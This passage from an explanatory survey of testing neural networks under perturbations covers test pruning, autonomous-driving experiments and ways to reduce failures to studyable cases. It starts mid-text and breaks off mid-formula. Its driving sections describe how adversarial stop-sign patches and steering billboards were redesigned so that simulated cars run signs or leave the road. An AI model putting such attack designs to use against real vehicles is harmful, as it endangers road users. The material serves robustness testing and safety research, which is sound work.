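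The researchers tested this on digits, small photographs, traffic signs, objects in street scenes and pairs of questions. For each task, they chose three perturbation types with five severities each. They trained the forest on 91 tests (one clean, 15 with a single perturbation and 75 with a pair) and used it to predict the results of the 125 tests with all three perturbations. They also ran those 125 tests to check the predictions. The error in average accuracy was below 7 per cent overall, and more than 90 per cent of the 216 individual estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true value. Those 216 include the 91 training tests, so the estimates for the other 125 may be somewhat less accurate. Where all three perturbations were at severity 3 or higher, the error reached 10.9 points on one task.

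Skipping 125 of 216 tests reduces the number of network runs by 58 per cent. TestifAI also stops a test once its accuracy settles, which it checks after every 100 images. Stopping early increased the reduction to between 61.6 and 83 per cent on the four image tasks but made no difference on the question pairs.

The potential saving is much larger with more types of perturbation. The table shows the count for 20 types at five severities, assuming 10,000 images per test and 10,000 images a second:

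| Perturbations combined | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 × 5 = 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 190 × 25 = 4,750 | 79 minutes |
| 3 | 1,140 × 125 = 142,500 | 40 hours |
| 4 | 4,845 × 625 = 3,028,125 | 35 days |

Running only the singles and pairs would avoid more than 99.8 per cent of these tests. The experiment measured a smaller saving because it had only three types, so singles and pairs made up a large share of the total. With four types, they account for 171 of 1,296 tests, so running only those would avoid 87 per cent. The forest's average squared error was similar for three and four types. The researchers did not test it on anything close to 20 types, so there is no evidence yet that it could accurately predict the results of the skipped tests at that scale.

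A random forest's predictions should also be treated with caution because it averages results it has already seen. It therefore cannot predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training data. If that lowest accuracy is 30 per cent, for a pair of perturbations, the forest cannot predict 10 per cent for a triple, even if that is the true figure. In the experiments, accuracy tended to fall further as more perturbations were combined. Adding results from a modest sample of triples to the training data improved the predictions. A tester can hold back some of those results to measure the error.

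TestifAI also predicts averages rather than individual failures. With 10,000 images, a prediction error of 7 percentage points amounts to 700 images, so a combination that causes 20 new errors would go undetected. The method suits questions such as which weather conditions a car should avoid. It cannot rule out rare failures, and it does not apply to optimised attacks, which have no natural scale of severity.

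Some combinations make an image unrecognisable, and a wrong label for such an image is weak evidence about the network. Arif and colleagues trained a second forest to predict image quality from the same singles and pairs, so that testers can exclude these combinations. Testers still have to choose the cut-off, because some images with equal quality scores were recognisable and others were not.

### Bisecting the severity scale

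For a single type of perturbation, a tester often wants the lowest severity that changes an image's label. If harm only grows with severity, the tester can start in the middle of the scale and rule out about half of the remaining levels with each run. Suppose a photograph's label changes at blur level 7 of 10 and above. The tester runs level 5 (label unchanged), level 8 (changed), level 6 (unchanged) and level 7 (changed), and has the answer after four runs.

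Four runs are always enough for ten levels, because there are 11 possible answers, counting "never", and four yes-or-no results can distinguish up to 16. In general, k levels require at most log₂(k + 1) runs, rounded up, which is three for five levels and seven for a hundred. The method therefore saves 40 per cent of the runs on a five-level scale such as ImageNet-C's and 93 per cent on a hundred-level one. *MuFF* (2025) uses binary search for the related task of finding altered versions of a network that a set of tests can distinguish from the original.

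The idea extends to pairs of perturbations if harm grows with the severity of both. For blur and fog at five levels each, the tester starts with the mildest blur and the thickest fog. If the label changes, it will also change for every stronger blur at that fog level, so the tester moves to thinner fog. If the label does not change, it will not change for any thinner fog at that blur level either, so the tester moves to stronger blur. Each run settles a row or column of the 5 by 5 grid, so nine runs are enough for all 25 combinations.

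Harm does not always grow with severity, as the next section shows, so bisection can miss failures. If the network fails on a photograph only at level 3, the tester runs levels 5, 8, 9 and 10, finds no failure and records the image as safe.

To test the assumption, the tester can run all ten levels on a random sample of images and count the images that fail at one level but pass at a higher one. For 300 images, this takes 3,000 runs. If there are no such images, their true rate is probably below 1 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). If there are some, the tester can apply bisection to the same results and count how often it gives the wrong answer. The check should cover each type of perturbation separately, because the assumption may hold for blur but not for rotation. For example, a network may misclassify an 8 turned by 90 degrees but classify it correctly at 180 degrees, where it looks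 like an 8 again.

If the tester draws new random noise for each level, an image may fail at level 4 and pass at level 5 by chance. Using the same noise pattern at every level and changing only its strength removes this source of reversals. During the main test, the tester can also keep checking the assumption behind bisection by running each image at one extra level, chosen at random from those assumed to be safe. This raises the number of runs per image from four to five and shows whether the assumption starts to fail on new data.

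### What each method needs, saves and can miss

These methods remove different kinds of tests, so a tester can combine them. For example, TestifAI can identify the worst combinations of weather, and bisection can then find the severity at which the network fails on each image. The methods' errors also accumulate, because each stage can prune tests that would have revealed a failure.

| Method | Needs | Saves | Can miss |
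|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | Weights | The network run for each low-ranked candidate | Failures from large or natural changes |
| Saliency-guided search | Usually weights | Simulator runs (30% found no failure, compared with 42.5% without the map) | Failures in areas with low saliency |
| BayesWarp | Class probabilities, and weights for the map | 31 of every 32 candidate steps | Failures outside the chosen region or too detailed for the grid |
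| BET | Class probabilities | Queries per failure, without skipping any candidate | Failures caused by scattered pixel changes |
| TestifAI | Labels for a whole data set and a scale of severity levels | 58–83% of network runs with three perturbation types | Rare failures, and triples worse than any pair |
| Severity bisection | Labels, and harm that only grows with severity | 60% of runs with ten levels | Failures at a mild level when higher levels are safe |

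## Keeping the perturbations that make the whole system fail

Most of the methods in the previous section rank a perturbation by how much it changes the network's output. In a car or a robot, this ranking can be misleading. The rest of the system may absorb a large error, so the tester spends time on a perturbation that never causes an accident. Small errors may also build up from frame to frame until the car leaves the road, and a tester who filters by output change would discard the perturbation that caused them.

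### One misread stop sign, frame by frame

A detector's output passes through several stages before the car reacts. A tracker links detections from successive frames, so it can keep following an object that the detector briefly misses. A planner decides what the car should do, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often detectors recognise stop signs covered with patterns designed to hide them. Suppose a car approaches such a sign at 30 miles per hour and YOLO v3, a widely used object detector, processes 20 frames a second. The car travels 0.67 metres per frame and needs about 15 metres to stop.

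| Distance to the sign | Frames | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–25 m | 30 | 0–12% | 0% |
| 25–20 m | 7 or 8 | 80% | 38% |
| 20–15 m | 7 or 8 | 100% | 90% |
| 15–5 m | 15 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose also that the tracker accepts an object after three detections in a row and drops it after five misses in a row, a setting used in the open-source driving system Autoware. The detector misses the altered sign in each of the first 30 frames. These misses do no harm, because the car is still far away and the detector would have missed most unaltered signs too. Over the next 5 metres, the detector finds the sign in about three frames, which may not be consecutive.

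Between 20 and 15 metres, the detector finds the sign nine times out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of three detections in a row before the car reaches 15 metres is about 97 per cent. After those three detections, the tracker keeps the sign on record, so a single missed frame makes no difference. The planner triggers a stop and the car brakes in time.

Other sensors help more with solid obstacles than with signs. If the camera misses a pedestrian, LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) may still detect them. The car's mechanics also limit the effect of an error. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) simulated a car that turns by at most 30 degrees a second at 40 km/h and processes 15 images a second. One wrong steering command can turn this car by only 2 degrees before the next image brings a new command, but fifteen in a row can turn it by 30 degrees.

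Driving software needs these safeguards even when nobody attacks it, because detectors lose objects in ordinary traffic. In *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha reports a 99th percentile of 31 consecutive missed frames for pedestrians and 59 for vehicles. A tracker that drops an object after five consecutive misses would lose it during a gap that long.

### Attacks that hid the sign without causing a violation

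Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks could get past these safeguards. They chose the strongest attack for each of four detectors (YOLO v2, v3 and v5, and Faster R-CNN), plus a second for YOLO v3. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector missed them. In a driving simulator, they deleted the same share of stop-sign detections before these reached the tracker. They ran each combination ten times at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

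The attacks kept the stop sign from being detected between 5 and 71 per cent of the time, averaged over distance. But the car always stopped for an altered sign in every setting where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one.

The 71 per cent figure overstates the effect of the strongest attack. It comes from YOLO v2, which could not recognise even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same count, an unaltered sign was "hidden" 66 per cent of the time. The absence of violations is also less conclusive than it seems, because finding none in ten runs per setting is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26 per cent.

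The researchers name two causes, both in the design of the attacks. One is that the attackers optimised their patterns for a range of image sizes and treated every size as equally likely. But a sign's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records many more small images than large ones. Driving from 40 metres to 20 takes twice as long as driving from 20 to 10, although the sign doubles in size both times. The number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s².

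The attackers had also ignored the distances at which missing the sign matters. If the detector first recognises the sign within the braking distance, the car cannot stop in time. Very far away, the detector cannot recognise the sign even without an attack. An attack must keep the sign hidden in the critical range between these two distances.

Wang and colleagues corrected both faults and repeated the tests. Over six combinations of attack, detector and speed, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70 per cent. These are the results for YOLO v2 at 25 miles per hour:

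| Version of the attack | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical range | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 33% | 0% |
| Realistic sizes | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Critical range | 79% | 67% | 100% |
| Both | 88% | 85% | 100% |

Realistic sizes raised the overall rate by only 3 percentage points, but the share of runs with a violation rose from zero to nine in ten. A tester who ranked attacks by the overall rate would have seen little difference between the two versions. The rate in the critical range shows the difference clearly, and testers can measure it without a simulator.

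How much of an attack the car can tolerate also depends on its settings. In one test at 35 miles per hour, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4, the attack caused violations in half of the runs with the Autoware tracker settings. The gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36. At that distance the detector often misses even an unaltered sign, so the car might have run some of these signs without an attack.

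The result for stop signs does not carry over to pedestrians. An older attack that was not redesigned, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs. These experiments used detectors that are now several years old and did not include a commercial driving system, so current cars need to be tested separately.

### Putting the simulator inside the search

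Steering is harder to test from recorded images than stop-sign detection, because every steering command changes what the camera records next. DeepBillboard, an earlier method, collects images from one normal drive past a roadside billboard, then optimises a billboard pattern to make the network steer wrongly on those images. If the pattern works, the car leaves its normal path, and the camera then records views that the optimisation did not include.

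DeepManeuver runs the simulator and the optimiser in turn:

1. The simulator produces the current camera image, with the billboard in it.
2. The program chooses a target steering command, such as full left.
3. The optimiser adjusts the pattern to move the network's command closer to the target. It also tries to keep the commands for all earlier images close to what the car actually did, because otherwise the new pattern would not have brought the car to its present position.
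4. The simulator moves the car forward one step, and the cycle repeats until the car is about to leave the road or has passed the billboard.

Von Stein and colleagues compared the methods on three road shapes, with two steering directions and three billboard resolutions. For each combination, they generated 50 billboards per method and drove past each one ten times. DeepManeuver's billboards forced the car off the road in 47 per cent of runs on average, compared with 26 per cent for DeepBillboard's.

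The simulator accounts for less than half of this gain. When the researchers gave DeepBillboard some of DeepManeuver's other features, mainly random noise during optimisation, its success rate rose to 38 per cent. Putting the simulator inside the search added the remaining 8.6 percentage points.

The benefit also varied widely. On a straight road with a medium-resolution billboard, DeepBillboard never forced the car off to the left, while DeepManeuver did so in 30 per cent of runs. Both methods forced it off to the right almost every time. On one curve, with the highest-resolution billboard, DeepManeuver did worse than DeepBillboard, succeeding in 3 per cent of runs compared with 18 per cent.

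The average steering error predicted these outcomes poorly. With the coarsest billboard on the straight road, DeepManeuver forced the car off to the left in 26 per cent of runs, yet the average error across all runs was slightly to the right. A tester who kept only perturbations with a large average error to the left would have discarded this one.

DeepManeuver can also aim for a sequence of positions. It made the car hit the billboard in nearly every run, cut a corner in 68 per cent and change lanes in just over half. It is slower than DeepBillboard because the optimiser runs again at every step. With the longest approach to the billboard, DeepManeuver took 405 seconds to generate one pattern, compared with 53 for DeepBillboard. The tests used one simulator and a simple steering network trained for a single track, and the researchers expect all the methods to do worse against a better network.

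### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compared the effects of perturbations on recorded data with their effects on a full-sized car. The study tested 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat driving along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings.

The car had two separate driving systems. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The other used LiDAR to find obstacles and plan a path around them. It grouped nearby laser points into objects with a geometric rule instead of a neural network, so its results show how a car handles perception errors in general.

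The researchers first applied every perturbation to a recorded drive. They measured how much the steering commands changed for the camera and what share of the original detections remained for LiDAR. They then checked whether the car's computer could apply each perturbation fast enough for live driving, within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a LiDAR scan. Five camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations were too slow, including the camera version of fog and two of the three LiDAR perturbations that removed the most detections. The researchers tested the remaining 56 on the road at 20 km/h. Each test began at the highest severity and moved to a lower one only after a failure.

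The published results can be used to check how well a filter based on recorded data would have worked. The table ranks the perturbations by their average effect on the recording and splits each list in half.

| | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations tested on the road | 36 | 20 |
| Caused a failure at one or more severities | 15 | 16 |
| Of these, in the half with larger effects on the recording | 13 | 9 |
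| Of these, in the half with smaller effects | 2 | 7 |

A tester who dropped the lower half of the list would have missed two of the 15 harmful perturbations for the camera and seven of the 16 for LiDAR. For LiDAR, that is little better than dropping half of the list at random.

One of the two camera perturbations in the lower half was a high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes gradual changes in brightness. It caused an eighth of the average squared steering error that artificial raindrops did. But when each was at its highest severity, the car completed the route with the raindrops and hit an obstacle near the end with the filter. JPEG compression, which Laugros and colleagues had dropped from their benchmark as harmless, made the car oversteer at three severity levels.

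The contrast was sharper for LiDAR. Randomly removing laser points made the detector lose up to 35 per cent of its original detections, but the car still finished the route. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered points, made it lose at most about 5 per cent, but the car failed at every severity. Five other LiDAR perturbations also caused failures at every severity. A large loss of detections was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the car to fail.

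Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that flickering explains many of the LiDAR failures. Parked cars vanished from the detector's output for a few frames and then reappeared, which may have kept the planner from settling on a stable path. An average over the whole drive hides the flickering, because ten scattered misses affect the average as much as ten consecutive ones.

Ranking the settings by their effects on the recording gave some indication of which would cause failures on the road. The rank correlation with those failures was 0.56 for the camera's steering error and 0.40 for lost LiDAR detections, where 1 means identical rankings. None of the five camera settings with the largest steering errors were among the five with the highest failure rates, but this is weak evidence. The road tests comprised only 119 runs, about one for each setting, so many settings probably tied for the highest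 failure rate.

Each setting was run only once, so chance could also have decided some close cases. Starting at the highest severity saved road time, but it assumes, as severity bisection does, that harm only grows with severity. One perturbation, which draws detected edges over the image, had its largest effect on the recording at the mildest level. The car passed at the highest level, so nobody tested the milder levels on the road.

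An artificial perturbation may also be milder than the real hazard. The car passed with artificial raindrops but failed all three runs with real raindrops, although those runs used a longer route. Across four real hazards (raindrops, mud on the windscreen, low sun and a wet road), the original network failed 11 of 12 runs. After further training on perturbed images, it completed all 12.

### Why an earlier benchmark found failures in every category

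In an earlier study, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) concluded that every category of image perturbation exposes failures. This seems to conflict with the road tests, where 21 of the 36 camera perturbations caused no failures.

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies count. The 2025 benchmark grouped its perturbations into categories such as noise, blur and weather, and a category can expose failures even if some of its members do not. For example, black zigzag lines caused no failures in either driving simulator, but they belong to the same category as black splatters, which caused 21 failures in 50 runs in one simulator. Eight other perturbations lowered the success rate by less than 10 percentage points in both simulators.

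The benchmark also gave each perturbation more chances to cause a failure than the real-car test did. Each perturbation ran at five severities on ten roads, for a total of 50 runs per simulator. Gaussian blur caused three failures in each set of 50. On the real car, it had one run at the highest severity and caused none. If a perturbation causes a failure in 6 per cent of runs, 50 runs will include at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time, but a single run will usually include none.

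The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Almost any kind of perturbation can cause a failure somewhere, but only some cause failures often, and these differ between systems. Artificial snow caused 35 failures in 50 runs in one simulator but two in the other, and the real car completed its route with snow at the highest severity. A tester who dropped snow because of the second simulator's results would have removed one of the most damaging perturbations for the first.

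Lambertenghi and colleagues did discard some perturbations before testing, for reasons that apply to any driving system. For example, they removed rotations that could turn the road upside down, because a person could not steer correctly from such an image either.

### Searching only where a wrong output could matter

A tester can also start from the system and work back to the network. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi use the example of an automatic emergency brake. A network decides whether there is an obstacle ahead, and the car must always stay at least 2 metres away from any obstacle.

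Their method analyses the car twice without running the network, once assuming the network is always right and once assuming it is always wrong. If the car stays safe even when the network is always wrong, errors in that situation don't matter. If the car breaks the rule even when the network is always right, the network's errors are not the cause. The remaining situations form the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on the network.

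For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, or 21 to stop at a safe distance from an obstacle. The network's classification doesn't affect the outcome if the obstacle appears in the lane 15 metres ahead, because the car cannot stop in time, or if it stands in a field beside the road, because the car will pass it anyway. The tester therefore only has to search for misclassified images of obstacles that appear in or near the lane more than 21 metres ahead.

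Within that region, the tester varies meaningful properties such as the brightness of the scene and the position of the other car, and runs the network on the resulting images. The tester then returns to the analysis of the whole car to check whether each misclassification leads to a violation. With the image network Inception-v3, Seshia and colleagues found one misclassified car that was too far away to be a hazard and another, slightly on the wrong side of the road, that was close enough to cause a violation.

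This pruning is safe only if the worst case is a network that is always wrong. That is plausible for braking but less so for steering. If a network never detects a parked van in the next lane, the car drives past it. If the van keeps appearing and disappearing in the network's detections, as objects did in the LiDAR tests, the planner may swerve back and forth. Neither of the two extreme analyses would reveal that danger.

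### Predicting dangerous faults before simulating them

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) prunes a wider class of tests. Fault injection corrupts a value in the driving software to test whether the car still drives safely. The paper's 41 fault types include noise in a camera frame, a vanished obstacle and a throttle stuck at its maximum. Any of them could occur at any moment of a drive, so there are too many combinations to simulate them all.

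Jha (Saurabh Jha, not the Jha who worked with Seshia) describes how the method, Bayesian fault injection, selects the faults worth simulating on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu:

1. The researchers draw a graph of which variables in the software influence which others, and use data from earlier drives to estimate the strength of each influence.
2. For each fault at each recorded moment, the graph predicts the resulting steering, throttle and braking.
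3. A simple model of the car's motion calculates the safety margin, which is the free distance ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop.
4. If the margin falls below zero, the researchers run the fault in the full simulator. Otherwise they skip it.

Suppose a car has 40 metres of free road and needs 25 to stop, so its safety margin is 15 metres. A fault that makes the car speed up until it needs 42 metres to stop would reduce the margin to −2 metres, so the fault would go to the simulator. A fault that raises the stopping distance to 30 metres would not go to the simulator, because it would leave a margin of 10 metres.

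The prediction in step 2 has to distinguish between observing a value and forcing it. In ordinary driving data, hard braking suggests an obstacle ahead, but braking caused by a fault is not evidence of one. The method therefore cuts the links from a corrupted variable back to its usual causes before calculating what happens next.

The method selected 561 faults as likely to cause a collision, and 460 of them (82 per cent) did so in simulation. Random sampling found no faults that caused a collision. The whole process took 4 hours, and the researchers report a 3,690-fold speed-up.

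That figure compares the method with simulating every possible fault, which would take nearly two years. It does not show how much faster the method is than another guided search, such as the saliency-guided search for the robot. The 18 per cent of false alarms waste only some simulator time. The number of dangerous faults the method skipped matters more for safety, and neither the speed-up nor the 82 per cent measures it.

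### When a model-level filter is safe

A filter that checks only the network's output is safe when that output is the end result. If an app shows a user the wrong name for a plant, the system has failed, because no tracker or planner follows the network that could compensate for the error or make it worse.

In a moving system such as a self-driving car, the tester can safely discard a perturbation that leaves every output exactly unchanged. If the first steering command stays the same, the car reaches the same position and the camera records the same scene, and the same reasoning applies to every later frame. The outputs must include everything the rest of the system uses, such as scores and the positions of detected objects.

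When a perturbation changes the output slightly, testers can use the filter to decide which tests to run first, but not to skip the rest. The choice of measure matters a lot here. For a stop sign or a pedestrian, the tester should record the longest unbroken run of misses within the critical range and compare it with the number that the tracker tolerates. This requires only recorded video and the car's braking distance, and it is much more closely related to the cause of an accident than an average over all frames.

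When a network's output affects its later inputs, as steering always does, only closed-loop tests, in which the car acts on that output, can show that a perturbation is inconsequential. The same is true when a planner reacts to flickering detections. These tests can begin in a simulator, but some must take place on the real vehicle. In the robot experiment in the previous section, the simulator failed to predict about a third of the real failures.

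## Reducing failing perturbations to cases a developer can study

Even a well-pruned test can produce thousands of failures, more than a developer can examine one by one. The tester can reduce these by removing failures that are not caused by a fault in the network, undoing changes that are not needed to cause a failure, and grouping failures that share a cause.

### Failures that are not the network's fault

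Most test generators start from an image with a known label, alter it until the network's answer changes, and assume that the true label has stayed the same. They therefore record a failure even when the perturbation has changed the true label, for example by making a 3 look like an 8.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption for five generators. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the network's possible labels. A picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier. Each generator produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits and 100 misclassified house numbers, all starting from a 5. Four of them also produced 20 misclassified ImageNet pictures each, starting from a pizza. Two people from a pool of 220 labelled each image, and the researchers left out images they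 disagreed on.

In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that were valid. The second is the percentage of valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and blocks of pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
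| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a generative model draws the image | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | The curves that make up a digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Multiplying the two figures gives the share of reported failures that were real errors. Averaged over the generators, this share was 76 per cent for handwritten digits and 82 per cent for ImageNet, but only 32 per cent for house numbers. Most of the images Sinvad generated for house numbers were valid, but nine out of ten of those valid images no longer showed a 5.

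Better image generators reduce the problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with three kinds of generative model and had 364 people assess the results. A simple model was good enough for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produced up to 80 per cent more valid images with the right label than the other two kinds.

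Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, that check validity automatically. Both use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of image badly, so the programs reject any image with a large rebuilding error. On average, they agreed with people on 78 per cent of the images.

The programs did much worse on some kinds of image. Many of DeepXplore's handwritten digits have a grey background, which the original digits never have. The human assessors agreed on 93 of these images, recognising 75 as digits and judging the other 18 invalid. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 and SelfOracle rejected 60, yet both accepted all 18 invalid images. On ImageNet the programs accepted every image, including four of Sinvad's in which people saw no real object.

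Neither program can detect a changed label, because a 5 that has become a 6 is still an ordinary digit. Wrongly rejecting a valid image also hides a real error, which is more serious than wasting a developer's time on an invalid one. A tester can therefore use these programs to decide which failures people should check first, but should not delete failures based on their results alone. People can label 100 randomly chosen failures to estimate the share that are real errors to within about 10 percentage points.

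An image can also be valid and keep its label but never occur in use. Riccio and Tonella point out that pixel changes like DLFuzz's are unlikely outside an attack or a camera fault. DLFuzz has some of the best scores in the table, but a tester interested only in weather and lighting could drop all its failures, while one worried about tampering should keep them.

### Undoing the changes that a failure does not need

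Suppose that changing eight pixels makes a network misread a digit, but only the changes to pixels 3 and 6 are needed. Delta debugging can find these two without trying all 256 subsets. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to the Mozilla web browser, whose developers received bug reports containing long web pages and wanted the shortest version of each that still crashed the browser.

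For the digit, each run restores some of the pixels to their original values and checks whether the label is still wrong:

1. The tester splits the pixels into halves, 1–4 and 5–8. Neither half is enough, because each contains only one of the needed pixels.
2. The tester splits them into four pairs. No pair is enough by itself, but the label is still wrong without pixels 1 and 2, so the tester drops those two.
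3. The label is also still wrong without pixels 7 and 8, which leaves 3, 4, 5 and 6.
4. Neither half of these four is enough, so the tester tries single pixels. The label stays wrong without pixel 4, and then without pixel 5.
5. Pixels 3 and 6 remain. Neither is enough alone, so the search stops.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning the failure disappears if the tester removes any single remaining change. It may not be the smallest subset that causes the failure, because the failure might persist if the tester removes several changes at once.

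This search takes 16 runs if the tester stores earlier results. Removing the pixels one at a time would take only eight, so delta debugging is not worthwhile for such a small perturbation. It saves many runs when a large perturbation contains only a few necessary changes. If one of 1,024 changed pixels is responsible, delta debugging finds it in ten halvings, which take at most 20 runs.

Suneja and colleagues used delta debugging to shorten whole inputs instead of perturbations. They took programs that a neural network had labelled as vulnerable to attack, and removed code for as long as the network kept that label and the program still compiled. More than 85 per cent of the programs could be shortened. They then used a conventional bug-finding tool to check whether each shortened program still contained the original vulnerability. The networks had detected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable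 programs, but this figure fell to around 60 per cent when the researchers counted only detections whose shortened program still contained the vulnerability. In the other detections, the network's answer apparently depended on something else in the code.

A faster method ranks the changes by their estimated influence. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks whose neurons communicate in on-off pulses and whose input pixels are either on or off. While building an attack, the program records how much each pixel flip affects the network's scores. It then uses binary search to find how many flips it can undo, starting with the least influential, before the attack stops working. This reduced the median number of changed pixels by about 10 per cent, from 389.5 to 351.5.

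Binary search needs about nine runs for 400 pixels, but the result may not be 1-minimal. In the eight-pixel example, suppose the ranking from least to most influential is 8, 1, 7, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6. The method removes pixels 8, 1 and 7 and stops at 3, leaving three unnecessary pixels. A tester could use the ranking to remove most of the changes and then run delta debugging on the rest.

*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for text that first replaces words with related ones until the classifier makes a mistake. The method then restores the original words one at a time, beginning with the least important. After restoring each word, it searches for new replacements for the words that are still changed, so that the mistake persists. It stops when it can't find any that work.

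On film reviews averaging 225 words, this method changed 2.3 per cent of the words, or about five per review. Three other attacks changed 5.1 to 8.7 per cent, or about 11 to 20 words. The comparison is between complete attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from restoring words. The method also picks new replacements as it runs, so the final text may be a different failure from the one it started with.

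A shortened failure is a new input, so the tester has to check its validity again. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the attack changes one word, turning "a good film" into "a harmless film". A reader might well find the second description less positive, in which case a different classification would be reasonable.

### Why a minimal subset is not "the" cause

Pixels 3 and 6 caused the failure in that example, but the pixels that delta debugging returns are not always the only ones that could cause it. Suppose the margin is 2.5, four of the pixels (1, 2, 5 and 6) each lower it by 1.3, and the other pixels have no effect. Any two of the four are enough to change the label, so there are six minimal pairs. Delta debugging returns 1 and 2 only because it tests the first half first. If the tester lists the pixels in reverse order, it returns 5 and 6.

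An experiment in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) suggests that such redundancy is common in optimised attacks. The researchers attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a single gradient step that changed pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the network's accuracy fell from 79 to 11 per cent. When they deleted a random 80 per cent of each perturbation, accuracy rose only to 17 per cent.

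The remaining 20 per cent was selected at random, so other random selections of the same size should work about as well. If two random fifths of a perturbation have no changes in common, each applied alone should leave about 17 per cent of the photographs correctly labelled. Even if these two groups of photographs do not overlap, at least 79 − 17 − 17 = 45 per cent of all the photographs would be labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly under each fifth alone. For these photographs, neither fifth can be the only cause of the wrong label.

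For example, a tenth of the worst-case shift is enough to change the label in the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, so any 308 of the 3,072 changes will change it.

The redundancy has limits. When the attack could change pixel values by only one level, deleting 80 per cent of the perturbation restored accuracy to within about 30 percentage points of the original. Niu and colleagues also split the perturbations from a stronger, multi-step attack into four bands, from broad shading to fine diagonal detail. The diagonal detail alone left accuracy at 70 per cent, while the other three bands together reduced it to zero.

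To check whether a failure has several minimal subsets, the tester can shuffle the order of the changes and repeat the reduction a few times. If the same pixels remain each time, they are probably necessary. If the subsets differ, the developer should see more than one, because a fix aimed at one subset may not stop the others from causing the failure.

### Many failures with the same cause

The number of failures is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a network has. In *See the Forest, not Trees*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2024) tested eight image networks with up to 1,988 kinds of change each. Forty-four of these were familiar, such as blur, rotation and snow, and the rest came from generative models that could, for example, turn an animal's head or open its mouth. The researchers included only changes they knew could make the network fail.

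They then varied the number of kinds of change the test could use from 10 to 1,000, while keeping the number of perturbed images the same. The number of failures did not rise as the variety grew, and for most guided searches it fell. A tester with ten kinds of change could therefore report as many failures as one with a thousand, yet miss nearly all the weaknesses the second found.

Guided searches make this worse because, once they find a few changes that cause failures, they keep using them to produce similar failures. With all 1,988 kinds of change available, the searches had not found a failure for every kind after 10,000 rounds. Yuan and colleagues then changed one rule so that the search stopped using a kind of change once it had caused a failure. With this rule, the search usually found a failure for every kind in fewer than 4,000 rounds.

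Testers can easily group failures by the change that produced them, because they already know which change they applied. But a list of 1,988 weaknesses is still too long to study, and a change that causes a failure in one image out of a thousand counts as much as one that causes a failure in half of them. So testers should also measure how often each change causes a failure and list the most frequent first. The generated changes also have no names, so someone has to look at the images to work out what each one does.

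When the failures come from an optimiser or ordinary photographs, the tester has to infer what they have in common. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tool called HUDD. For each misclassified image, HUDD calculates how much every neuron contributed to the answer. It then groups images with similar patterns of contributions, repeatedly merging the closest groups until further merging would combine images that differ too much.

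Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks from the car industry, including one that tracks where a driver is looking. For each network, it sorted between 506 and 5,371 failing images into 11 to 20 groups. The method can reveal rare conditions that don't show up in an average, such as a head turned so far that one eye is barely visible. A person still has to look at each group and decide what its images share.

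#### Selecting failures that differ

A tester who can afford to examine only 100 images needs a selection that covers as many different faults as possible. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, choose images from a large unlabelled collection by combining two scores. One measures the network's uncertainty:

uncertainty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_m²),

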